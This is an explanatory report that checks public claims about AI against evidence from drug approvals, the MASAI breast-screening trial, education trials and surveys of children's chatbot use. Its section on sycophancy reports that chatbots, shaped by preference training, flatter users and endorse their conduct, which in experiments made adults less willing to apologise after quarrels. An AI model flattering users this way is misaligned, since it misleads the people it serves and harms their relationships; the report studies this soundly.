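There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, but a reasonable one is a drug whose target was identified by a machine-learning system, or whose molecule was proposed or selected by one. Rentosertib meets both criteria. Zasocitinib meets the second, if helping to choose among compounds is enough. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma now in phase 3, arguably meets the second too, though this is more doubtful. Its maker, Generate Biomedicines, says the antibody was "optimized using AI".

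Even on this generous definition, the FDA had not approved any new drug discovered with AI when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026.

In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used machine learning to search medical knowledge for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in 2022. AI had found a new use for an old drug, which comes close to discovering a new one. The finding must have saved some lives, though other researchers might well have tried the same drug soon afterwards.

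Sidley said that AI had "already discovered new drugs". He was right if a drug means a new molecule that has done well in patients, and rentosertib is his best example. But most listeners to a radio show would probably have taken him to mean medicines that a doctor can prescribe. In that sense he was wrong in March and would still have been wrong in November.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has done more for patients so far by helping doctors read images. The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which tested AI in Sweden's public breast screening programme. *The Lancet* published its main results in January 2026, about six weeks before Sidley's interview.

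Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, the X-ray image used in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, an AI system sorted the images for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas.

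| Result | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. It also gives the detection rates in the table.

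Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the most important test here, since a system could easily save work by overlooking cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that could be chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, so it passed narrowly. This showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

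AI-supported screening found more cancers, but whether that is good for the women depends on which cancers they were. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused any trouble. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that overdiagnosis was not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the trial can't settle the question because, as Sánchez notes, it measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer turned up as interval cancers. The other 60 or so might have appeared in later screening rounds, or might never have appeared.

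The saving in work is much less ambiguous. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, and MASAI found that with AI they could do 44% less reading without missing more cancers. This is a benefit in routine care, and there is good evidence that AI caused it. That evidence was already available in March to anyone checking the "zero value" claim.

Results for other uses of AI in medicine are more mixed. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 54.8% of patients when software pointed out growths during the colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without it. But in a trial of harder diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently made poor use of its advice. A widely used program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,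 did badly when outside researchers tested it. Sánchez also discusses whether doctors lose skills by relying on AI, which the next section covers as part of the wider question of learning.

### Will AI cure cancer by 2029?

Sidley expected AI to find a cure for cancer between 2027 and 2029, a very bold forecast.

Cancer is a group of well over a hundred diseases that start in different tissues and from different genetic faults. The cells of a single tumour can also differ, so a drug may kill most of them and leave a few resistant ones to grow back. Doctors can already cure some cancers, such as most testicular cancers and many childhood leukaemias, with treatments that do little for others. A single cure for all cancers would have to work in a way nobody has yet found.

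Time is just as big a problem. By the FDA's figures, a drug that entered phase 1 today would take at least about two years to get through all three phases, and could take more than six, not counting the animal tests before or the regulator's review after. So a cure that reached patients by the end of 2029 would almost certainly have to be in human trials already, or very close to them. Rentosertib had good phase 2a results in June 2025, but its phase 3 results are not due until October 2029.

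Regulators sometimes approve cancer drugs faster on evidence that they shrink tumours, but a shrinking tumour isn't a cure. To call a patient cured, doctors need to see that the cancer stays away, which takes five years or more for many cancers, so a patient could receive a drug that cures them in 2027 and doctors still might not know it in 2029.

Sidley's forecast would have been much more plausible if he had predicted only that AI would help to find a useful new drug for some cancer, though perhaps not by 2029. Suppose that 20 cancer drugs discovered with AI entered phase 1, and that each had a 6.5% chance of getting through all three phases. If their outcomes were independent, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one succeeded.

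Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who trained in biophysics, made the best-known case for much faster progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he argued that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and that it might cut both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more. He has an obvious commercial interest in people believing this, but he took the slowness of trials and experiments seriously. He counts the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, and even this forecast is slower than Sidley's.

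Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* similarly argues that science often depends on a small number of exceptionally able people, and that AI could replace hundreds of thousands of working scientists with hundreds of millions of AI agents. This is easier to believe after a year in which AI agents helped solve two of the hardest problems in mathematics.

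But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an answer without an experiment, which isn't true of biology. Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with an analyst who studies the productivity of drug research, makes the counterargument that computing in biology is often "data-limited rather than algorithm-limited", and that new data is often slow to produce. AlphaFold fits this argument well, because it succeeded partly thanks to a large, reliable collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent 50 years building. There is no comparable collection of data on how new molecules affect people with cancer, and the only way to build one is to treat patients and wait for the results.

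Scannell is also known for Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to about 2010. Computers became millions of times faster over the same period, so better tools for one part of the work do not necessarily produce more drugs. This history doesn't prove that AI will disappoint too, since today's systems can do far more than run calculations faster, but it is a good reason to wait for results from patients.

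People in the field are investing heavily, but their expectations are moderate. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum reported in November that Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, had raised $5 billion. He was optimistic that AI would lead to better drugs but "highly doubtful" that it would cure most diseases in the next ten years.

The optimists may be right about the long run. If AI agents can design better experiments, predict which drugs will fail and run laboratories around the clock, they could shorten much more of drug development than the search for molecules. The pace of progress in 2026 is a reason to be careful about saying what AI can't do. But Sidley's forecast holds only if all of this has already happened, and the best-tested use of AI in cancer today is helping radiologists detect it.

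## Does AI help pupils learn, or stop them thinking?

Sidley said AI had "powered schools" that gave children a better education, while Wierzycka thinks that people who use it do not learn and forget how to work through a problem. Experiments support both views. Pupils have learned more with AI when teachers built it into lessons, and less when the pupils used a chatbot to get answers. The evidence on unsupervised homework, which Wierzycka complained about in June, mostly supports her. Her broader claim that people become "stupider" has much weaker support, because no study has yet shown a lasting loss of the ability to think.

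### One homework problem

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. A shopping list is a harmless everyday example, because the shopper only needs the groceries. Homework is different because the teacher doesn't need the answer and wants the pupil to learn how to solve similar problems.

Take this problem:

(7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6

To solve it, a pupil has to work out the brackets first, rewriting 1/2 as 4/8 and subtracting to get 3/8, then multiply to get 15/48 and simplify that to 5/16. A pupil who wrongly believes that you subtract fractions by subtracting the tops and the bottoms separately would get 6/6, or 1, for the brackets and 5/6 for the final answer.

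If the pupil pastes the problem into a chatbot, they get 5/16 within seconds and full marks for the homework. But they never tried to subtract the fractions, so they use the same wrong method in the exam and get 5/6. A worked solution might help, though a pupil can easily follow each line and still be unable to do the next problem alone. The full marks also mislead the teacher, who would otherwise have noticed the mistake.

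A tutor that gives hints first asks the pupil to attempt the problem. If the pupil answers 1 for the brackets, the tutor asks whether taking something away from 7/8 can leave more than 7/8. It then asks how many eighths make a half, and the pupil does the rest. This is slower and less pleasant, but the pupil has found the mistake and practised the right method, which the exam will require.

The problem comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, who gave fractions like these to American adults recruited online. In their larger experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, everyone first did three easy problems alone. They then did 11 more, and a randomly chosen half or so had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three final problems.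 People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. (A first experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had probably removed more of the weak participants from one group than from the other.)

Most people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted answers may have cared less, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting anything right.

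### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) avoided this problem by assigning different chatbots at random. The study involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty maths classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute practice sessions, according to PsyPost. Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version of the same model, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The rest had only their usual materials. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI.

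| Group | Marks in practice, compared with no AI | Marks in the later exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% loss is a real harm, though smaller than it sounds. It equals 0.19 standard deviations, the unit researchers use to compare gains on different tests. That would move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about eight places lower.

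The tutor version more than doubled practice marks, yet its users learned no more than pupils who had no AI. So schools can infer almost nothing about learning from marks earned with AI, even when the tool is well designed. The experiment is good evidence for Wierzycka's complaint about answers on demand. It doesn't support Sidley, because the hints prevented a loss in learning but didn't produce a gain.

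### Trials in which pupils learned more

Sidley could have cited better evidence in March. The World Bank tested an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, where pupils aged about 15 practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4. They worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied the opening prompts, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor, and kept pupils on task. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that English scores rose by 0.24 standard deviations compared with those of pupils who had applied but lost a lottery for places. Scores on the school's own English exam, which covered much more than the programme did, rose by 0.21.

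This was a good result for six weeks, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. The comparison group got no after-school sessions, so the AI group also had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. Many pupils missed the final test, which was taken by 64% of the AI group and only 50% of the comparison group. De Simone and colleagues checked how much the missing pupils could have distorted the result and still found a gain. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the calculations for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. This rules out arithmetical mistakes but can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra lessons.

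A trial in Sierra Leone dealt with this weakness. Google's LearnLM Team and the organisation Fab AI tested a feature of Google's chatbot Gemini that guides pupils with questions. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half the classes used Gemini in place of some ordinary lessons, so they got no extra time, and teachers in both groups had the same training. After about two months, the Gemini classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead, according to the LearnLM Team's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the exams. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation.

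AI can also help teachers. Tutor CoPilot, tested in American online tutoring, suggests what tutors might say next to a pupil who is stuck. De Simone and colleagues report that pupils whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, gives a gain of nine points for inexperienced tutors, apparently from the same trial. The larger gain for inexperienced tutors makes sense, because an expert already knows what to ask.

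*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils in which the AI drafted messages and human tutors checked each one before sending it. Pupils tutored this way then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils tutored by humans alone. Because the trial was small and closely supervised, it is not evidence that a school could leave children alone with the software.

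The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026), covered about 7,200 students in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. Their teachers designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions, practice exams and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. Students with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those still waiting on exams taken without AI. Part of this gain may come from teachers rethinking their courses, with technical help from the researchers, rather than from AI. The students with AI were no more engaged or satisfied than the others, so enthusiasm probably doesn't explain the gain.

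All these programmes shaped how people used AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave students ordinary ChatGPT and let them decide how to use it. The 211 undergraduates at an American college had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their later score by 25.5 percentage points, but the real gain was 3.9.

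| Trial | Learners | How they used AI | Change on tests without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high school | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high school | Tutor that gives hints | −0.01 |
| De Simone and colleagues | Nigerian secondary school | Extra sessions led by teachers | +0.24 |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | Sierra Leonean secondary school | Tutor in normal lessons | +0.26 |
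| Li and colleagues | Students at 19 universities | Tools designed by their teachers | +0.32 |
| Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | As they liked, for up to 35 minutes | +0.21 after a week |

Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 earlier experiments and got a gain of 0.19. Ordinary educational programmes tested in trials have a median effect of about 0.10, so AI teaching is a useful but modest improvement. A 2025 review of studies on ChatGPT reported a much larger gain of 0.867, but the journal retracted the review because of discrepancies in the analysis, as Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) explains. Two critics had found, among other faults, that the review failed to weight the studies properly.

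### Why the same chatbot can help or harm

AI can help students learn even when it isn't limited to giving hints. The American students learned more with an ordinary chatbot that would have written their whole essay. Contractor and Reyes explain this with a simple model. Effort normally gives a student both a better essay and more knowledge. If AI explains the subject, the student learns more from each minute of reading, but if it writes the essay, further effort no longer improves the essay, so the student has less reason to make any. Whether the student learns more overall depends on which effect is larger.

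In their experiment, most students used ChatGPT mainly to explain things. The few who had it do the work handed in much better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. There were probably fewer than ten such students, so this pattern is only suggestive.

The conditions also encouraged people to learn. The students knew they would be tested, they could earn money by doing well, and most stayed for nearly the full 35 minutes with or without AI. A teenager doing homework, by contrast, can finish fastest by copying the answer. Advice may not solve this. In a British laboratory experiment described by Contractor and Reyes, written guidance on using ChatGPT for learning led participants to paste in questions less often but didn't raise their exam scores.

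### Homework without supervision

Two large studies from 2026 examine what students do when left to themselves. Neither is an experiment, so their findings need more caution than those of the trials.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an American platform for learning maths. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to move points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. Among college students it fell by 27%, and among ten- and eleven-year-olds it hardly changed. In college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

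On supervised placement tests, where students had to work alone, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would previously have solved a problem, about 64% would now. The 25% estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%, and the records don't show who used a chatbot. FutureEd rightly warns that the paper doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much harm it does. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation other than chatbot use for why students sped up only on problems they could paste, and only when unsupervised.

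*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. Pupils reported when they had started using AI, and the researchers compared their marks before and after with those of pupils who never started. Six months after starting, homework marks were 18% higher, and the time spent on each assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes. Marks in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. After about two years, scores in the entrance exams for high school and college had fallen by 24% and 18%.

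These losses look too large to accept without question. The drop in monthly exams equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil into the bottom tenth. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging several subjects makes this figure about twice as large as it would be in a single subject, but even half of it is more than three times the Turkish loss. Losing interest in school may lead a pupil both to start using AI and to get worse marks, which would exaggerate AI's apparent effect. By June 2025 about 80% of pupils used AI, so those who had never tried it were an unusual comparison group.

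However, the details fit the homework explanation well. About four in five users finished their assignments faster than even the quickest non-users, and the losses were concentrated in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else got similar exam results. The World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* called the results "alarming" and contrasted them with the carefully designed tools the bank has been testing, which include the Nigerian programme. The Nigerian results don't contradict the Chinese ones, because supervised pupils in Benin City had to talk to the chatbot, while most users in China apparently let it do the work.

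Wierzycka's remark about children who have ChatGPT do their homework therefore fairly describes a common and harmful habit. But she blames it on AI in general, even though the same software helped pupils whose teachers used it differently.

### Does AI weaken thinking itself?

A pupil who copies the answers to fraction problems doesn't learn fractions. Wierzycka made a stronger claim in the podcast, because becoming "stupider" would mean losing an ability you already had or getting worse at thinking in general. There is little evidence for either.

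People who worry that AI stops pupils thinking often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and colleagues. In the study, 54 adults wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while a headset recorded their brains' electrical activity. In the ChatGPT group, activity in different parts of the brain was less closely connected, and most people could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. In a final session, some of this group wrote unaided, and their brains still appeared less engaged than those of people who had written unaided all along.

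Only 18 people came back for that session, about nine in each group, far too few for a firm conclusion. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone also noted that the unaided writers had already written without help three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time, so practice alone could explain the difference. Less brain activity during an easier task isn't damage. The MIT team itself asked journalists not to report that ChatGPT makes people stupid.

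A Polish study of experienced doctors is more worrying because it measured a skill that matters to patients. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in four centres, before and after the centres began using it to point out suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the software doing it.

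But the researchers compared two different sets of patients, 795 before and 648 after, and didn't assign anyone at random. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. Liu and colleagues therefore class the study as only correlational evidence. The loss would matter most when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it, since doctors in the trial described earlier found growths in more patients when they had such help.

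Liu and colleagues looked for a change in people's willingness to keep trying. In their first fractions experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the larger fractions experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. They tested people minutes after taking the assistant away, so some may have skipped problems just because they were annoyed.

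To show a lasting decline, researchers would have to measure people's ability before they start using AI, assign some of them at random to use it for months or years, and test everyone without it. They would then have to take AI away, let people practise, and test them again much later. If the AI group caught up within a few weeks, they had only been out of practice. To show that thinking in general had suffered, researchers would also have to test people on tasks they had never handed to AI.

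No published study seems to have done all of this. The Chinese entrance exam data come closest to covering the time needed, but the pupils kept using AI throughout, so nobody knows how quickly they would recover if they stopped. Strömberg and colleagues found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in mid-2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting. A child could still suffer permanent harm without such a decline, because somebody who leaves school at 18 without having learned fractions may never get another good opportunity to learn them.

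### Schools run by AI

The best-known of the "powered schools" Sidley may have had in mind is Alpha School, a chain of American private schools that started in Austin, Texas. Its pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects from software, while adults called guides motivate them instead of giving lessons. They spend the rest of the day on workshops and projects. Alpha says its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others and reach very high scores on standard tests.

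The scores may be accurate, but they can't show that the software caused them. Most campuses charge tens of thousands of dollars a year, so the pupils mostly come from rich families who care a lot about education, and such children tend to do well anywhere. Measuring progress instead of final scores only partly solves this problem, because these children may also learn faster, and those who dislike the method can leave. A fair test would offer places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers, as the World Bank did in Nigeria. Even that would measure the combined effect of the AI, small groups, guides and workshops. No independent trial of this kind has turned up.

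Alpha has also used AI-generated lesson plans with errors and flawed questions, according to an investigation mentioned in an article on the site of the National Education Policy Center, an American research centre. Relying on AI for materials can be a problem in ordinary schools too. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers, describes a 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of Turkish private schools. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish experiment, told FutureEd that teachers were using AI "as a replacement with very minimal interaction". In the trials with good results, teachers put more work into their lessons because of AI, which is nearly the opposite of running a school on software.

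### The OECD's assessment, and South Africa

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, launched on 20 January in the same week as the Davos meeting, starts from worries similar to Wierzycka's but reaches a more moderate conclusion. According to the OECD, pupils who hand tasks to general chatbots submit better work without real gains in learning, whereas tools with a clear teaching purpose tend to produce lasting improvements. It recommends that governments support the development of such tools and that pupils first learn basic skills without AI. The trials published since mostly fit this view, though the results for the American undergraduates show that a general chatbot can also teach people who want to learn.

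The report's editorial overstates one finding. It gives the practice gains for both Turkish chatbots and then says that pupils did 17% worse once they lost access, as if this happened to both groups. Only pupils who used the plain chatbot did worse. A reader could easily conclude that even a carefully designed chatbot harms learning, but the experiment showed that it didn't.

None of these trials took place in South Africa, and we found no randomised trial of AI tutoring in schools there. Better teaching would help a great deal, since about 81% of South African ten-year-olds could not read for meaning in a 2021 international test. The closest evidence comes from Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana. De Simone and colleagues mention the Ghanaian trial, in which pupils who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations.

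But the pupils who most need help may get the least from AI. In Nigeria, better-off pupils and those with higher marks gained more. In Sierra Leone, the average gain was 0.26, but the researchers estimate that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. The chatbot teaches through written questions, and the Google team suspects that weak reading is one of the obstacles.

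## Are chatbots replacing children's friendships and weakening empathy?

Wierzycka came back from Davos believing that chatbots are replacing children's friends and that children are losing empathy as a result. Experiments show that chatbots flatter people and that this flattery leaves adults less willing to make up after a quarrel. A minority of American children treat chatbots as friends. The evidence that this leaves them with less human company is mixed and comes mostly from studies of adults, and no study has yet shown that chatbots reduce children's empathy.

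### What speakers at Davos said about children

Several sessions in January 2026 dealt with AI and children, and no published report identifies which ones Wierzycka attended. A panel on loneliness on 21 January comes close to her account. One speaker was Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for teenagers' worsening mental health. He said social media companies had hacked children's attention and that AI companions were now "attachment hacking", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on the Hyper Connected and the Hyper Lonely* (2026). An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Haidt used "attachment" to mean the bond between a young mammal and its parent, which he considers the foundation of adult love. He said that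 friendships are awkward and take a lot of practice, and that companions take away that practice.

The moderator, organisational psychologist Adam Grant, worried that such a relationship is one-sided, because "you cannot add any value to an AI companion". Jenny Kim, a young software engineer from South Korea, disagreed with both men. She sometimes asks a chatbot for reassurance when she is nervous and her friends are in another time zone, but she said it was "not a replacement for them".

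Haidt also spoke that day at a TIME roundtable, where he talked mainly about phones. He thought children did not need them until "at least high school" and told parents to think more about habits than about total restriction, TIME reported. He came closer to Wierzycka's words in an interview with the World Economic Forum at Davos, in which he predicted that children would grow up "with chatbots as their best friends" and would not learn how to deal with people. Wierzycka may have heard someone else. Sherry Turkle of MIT, who has studied people's relationships with technology for over 40 years, took part in another session, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum*. A discussion with the historian Yuval Noah Harari ended with worries about the "biggest psychological experiment in history", meaning children growing up with AI, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

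The loneliness panel offered little evidence about chatbots. Haidt said the share of American 18-year-olds who feel that their lives are meaningless stayed at 8% or 9% until 2011 and then doubled within about a decade. Chatbots can't explain a rise that began ten years before ChatGPT. Grant said he thought most young people in most developed countries would say they relied on an AI companion for emotional support, far more than the surveys below suggest.

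In the podcast, Wierzycka said AI was replacing children's relationships "in many cases", as iAfrica quotes her. In June she told van Niekerk that children showed "a decline in empathy levels, because your social connections are disappearing". Her argument therefore has four links:

1. Many children use chatbots as companions.
2. The chatbots tell them what they want to hear.
3. This displaces contact with people.
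4. Children's empathy falls as a result.

Her conclusion about empathy needs all four, but a child could come to harm even if the last one is false.

### How many children have a chatbot for a friend?

The most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for Common Sense Media. This American organisation campaigns for children's safety online and recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. The survey described companions to teenagers as "like digital friends or characters" they could talk to whenever they wanted. The definition included ChatGPT if they used it as a companion, but excluded homework helpers.

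Even so, Education Week (2025) reports that Robb has wondered whether some teenagers confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Their other answers suggest that many either confused the two or had only tried a companion out of curiosity. When asked how they used or viewed companions, 46% chose "as a tool or program", and only 9% chose "as a friend or best friend".

A few months later, the Pew Research Center asked teenagers of the same age what they had ever used chatbots for, without mentioning companions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The newest large survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), included children as young as nine and asked respondents whom they would turn to first.

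| Survey | American children asked | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | How often do you interact with AI companions? | 72% had at least once, 13% did daily |
| Robb and Mann | The same | How do you use or view AI companions? | 12% for emotional or mental health support, 9% as a friend or best friend |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Have you ever used chatbots for this? | 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
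| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Whom would you talk to first about your feelings or personal problems? | 56% a trusted adult, 32% a friend, 5% a chatbot |

The two 2025 surveys have very different headline figures, but in both, 12% of teenagers used AI for emotional support. About one in eight is therefore a much better estimate of emotional use than 72%. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so the 9% who see a companion as a friend would still be nearly two million children.

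The habit may be more common now, but the 2026 survey's higher figure doesn't prove it, because its question was broader than Pew's. In that survey, 37% of children who use AI said they had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it at least once. Among users aged nine to twelve, the figure was 29%. Only 5% of all users did this daily. A quarter of those who had ever done it said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did.

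Children who are already struggling are the most likely to do this. A chatbot would be the first choice for 14% of children who often feel lonely, but only 3% of those who rarely or never do. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of adolescents, also concludes that chatbots which talk like a friend appeal most to young people who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. Wierzycka's "in many cases" is fair if it means millions of children, but most children do not have a chatbot as their best friend.

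### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. It comes partly from how developers train chatbots. After a language model has learned to produce text, people compare pairs of its answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second program, which scores answers by how much it predicts people will like them. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

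Training can turn a modest human preference for agreement into a strong habit in a chatbot, without anybody intending it. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she has stopped speaking to a friend who forgot her birthday. The chatbot could say she is right to protect herself, or it could ask whether the friend might have had a bad week. If 60 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, it gets the higher score. Training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score each time, so it can end up giving the comforting answer in nearly every such conversation, even though 40 people preferred the other one.

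In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering. The company said it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other signals that had kept flattery in check.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was in 11 chatbots from American, Chinese and French developers. On average, the chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the chatbots took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

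The second step in Wierzycka's argument is well supported, at least for the models in the study, some of which are now old. Her example of the bullied child doesn't show the danger very well, because that child needs support and a good friend would say much the same. A bully asking for comfort would be a better example, because flattering that child does more damage.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

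Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect of flattery on 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that did not. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

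People who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right. Their willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point lower, a drop of 10%. The effects were larger when other participants read a single answer about an imagined quarrel, and their willingness fell by 21% to 28%. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a flattering answer, compared with 75% after a critical one.

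When people were told that a machine had written an answer, they trusted it less than one supposedly from a human, but it influenced them just as much. People also rated flattering answers as better and said they would be more likely to come back for advice. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives companies a commercial reason to leave the flattery in. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said sycophancy was making people "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic", according to Fortune (2026).

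That is a little stronger than the experiments allow. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than from flattery. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts or builds up over hundreds of conversations.

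The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment were 38 years old on average. Children might be more susceptible. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) cites a warning from the American Psychological Association that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy or intentions. But that is a reason to run the experiment with teenagers, which Cheng and colleagues did not do.

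### Lonely children and heavy users

Children who use AI a lot are lonelier. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The same figures could arise even if AI had no effect on loneliness.

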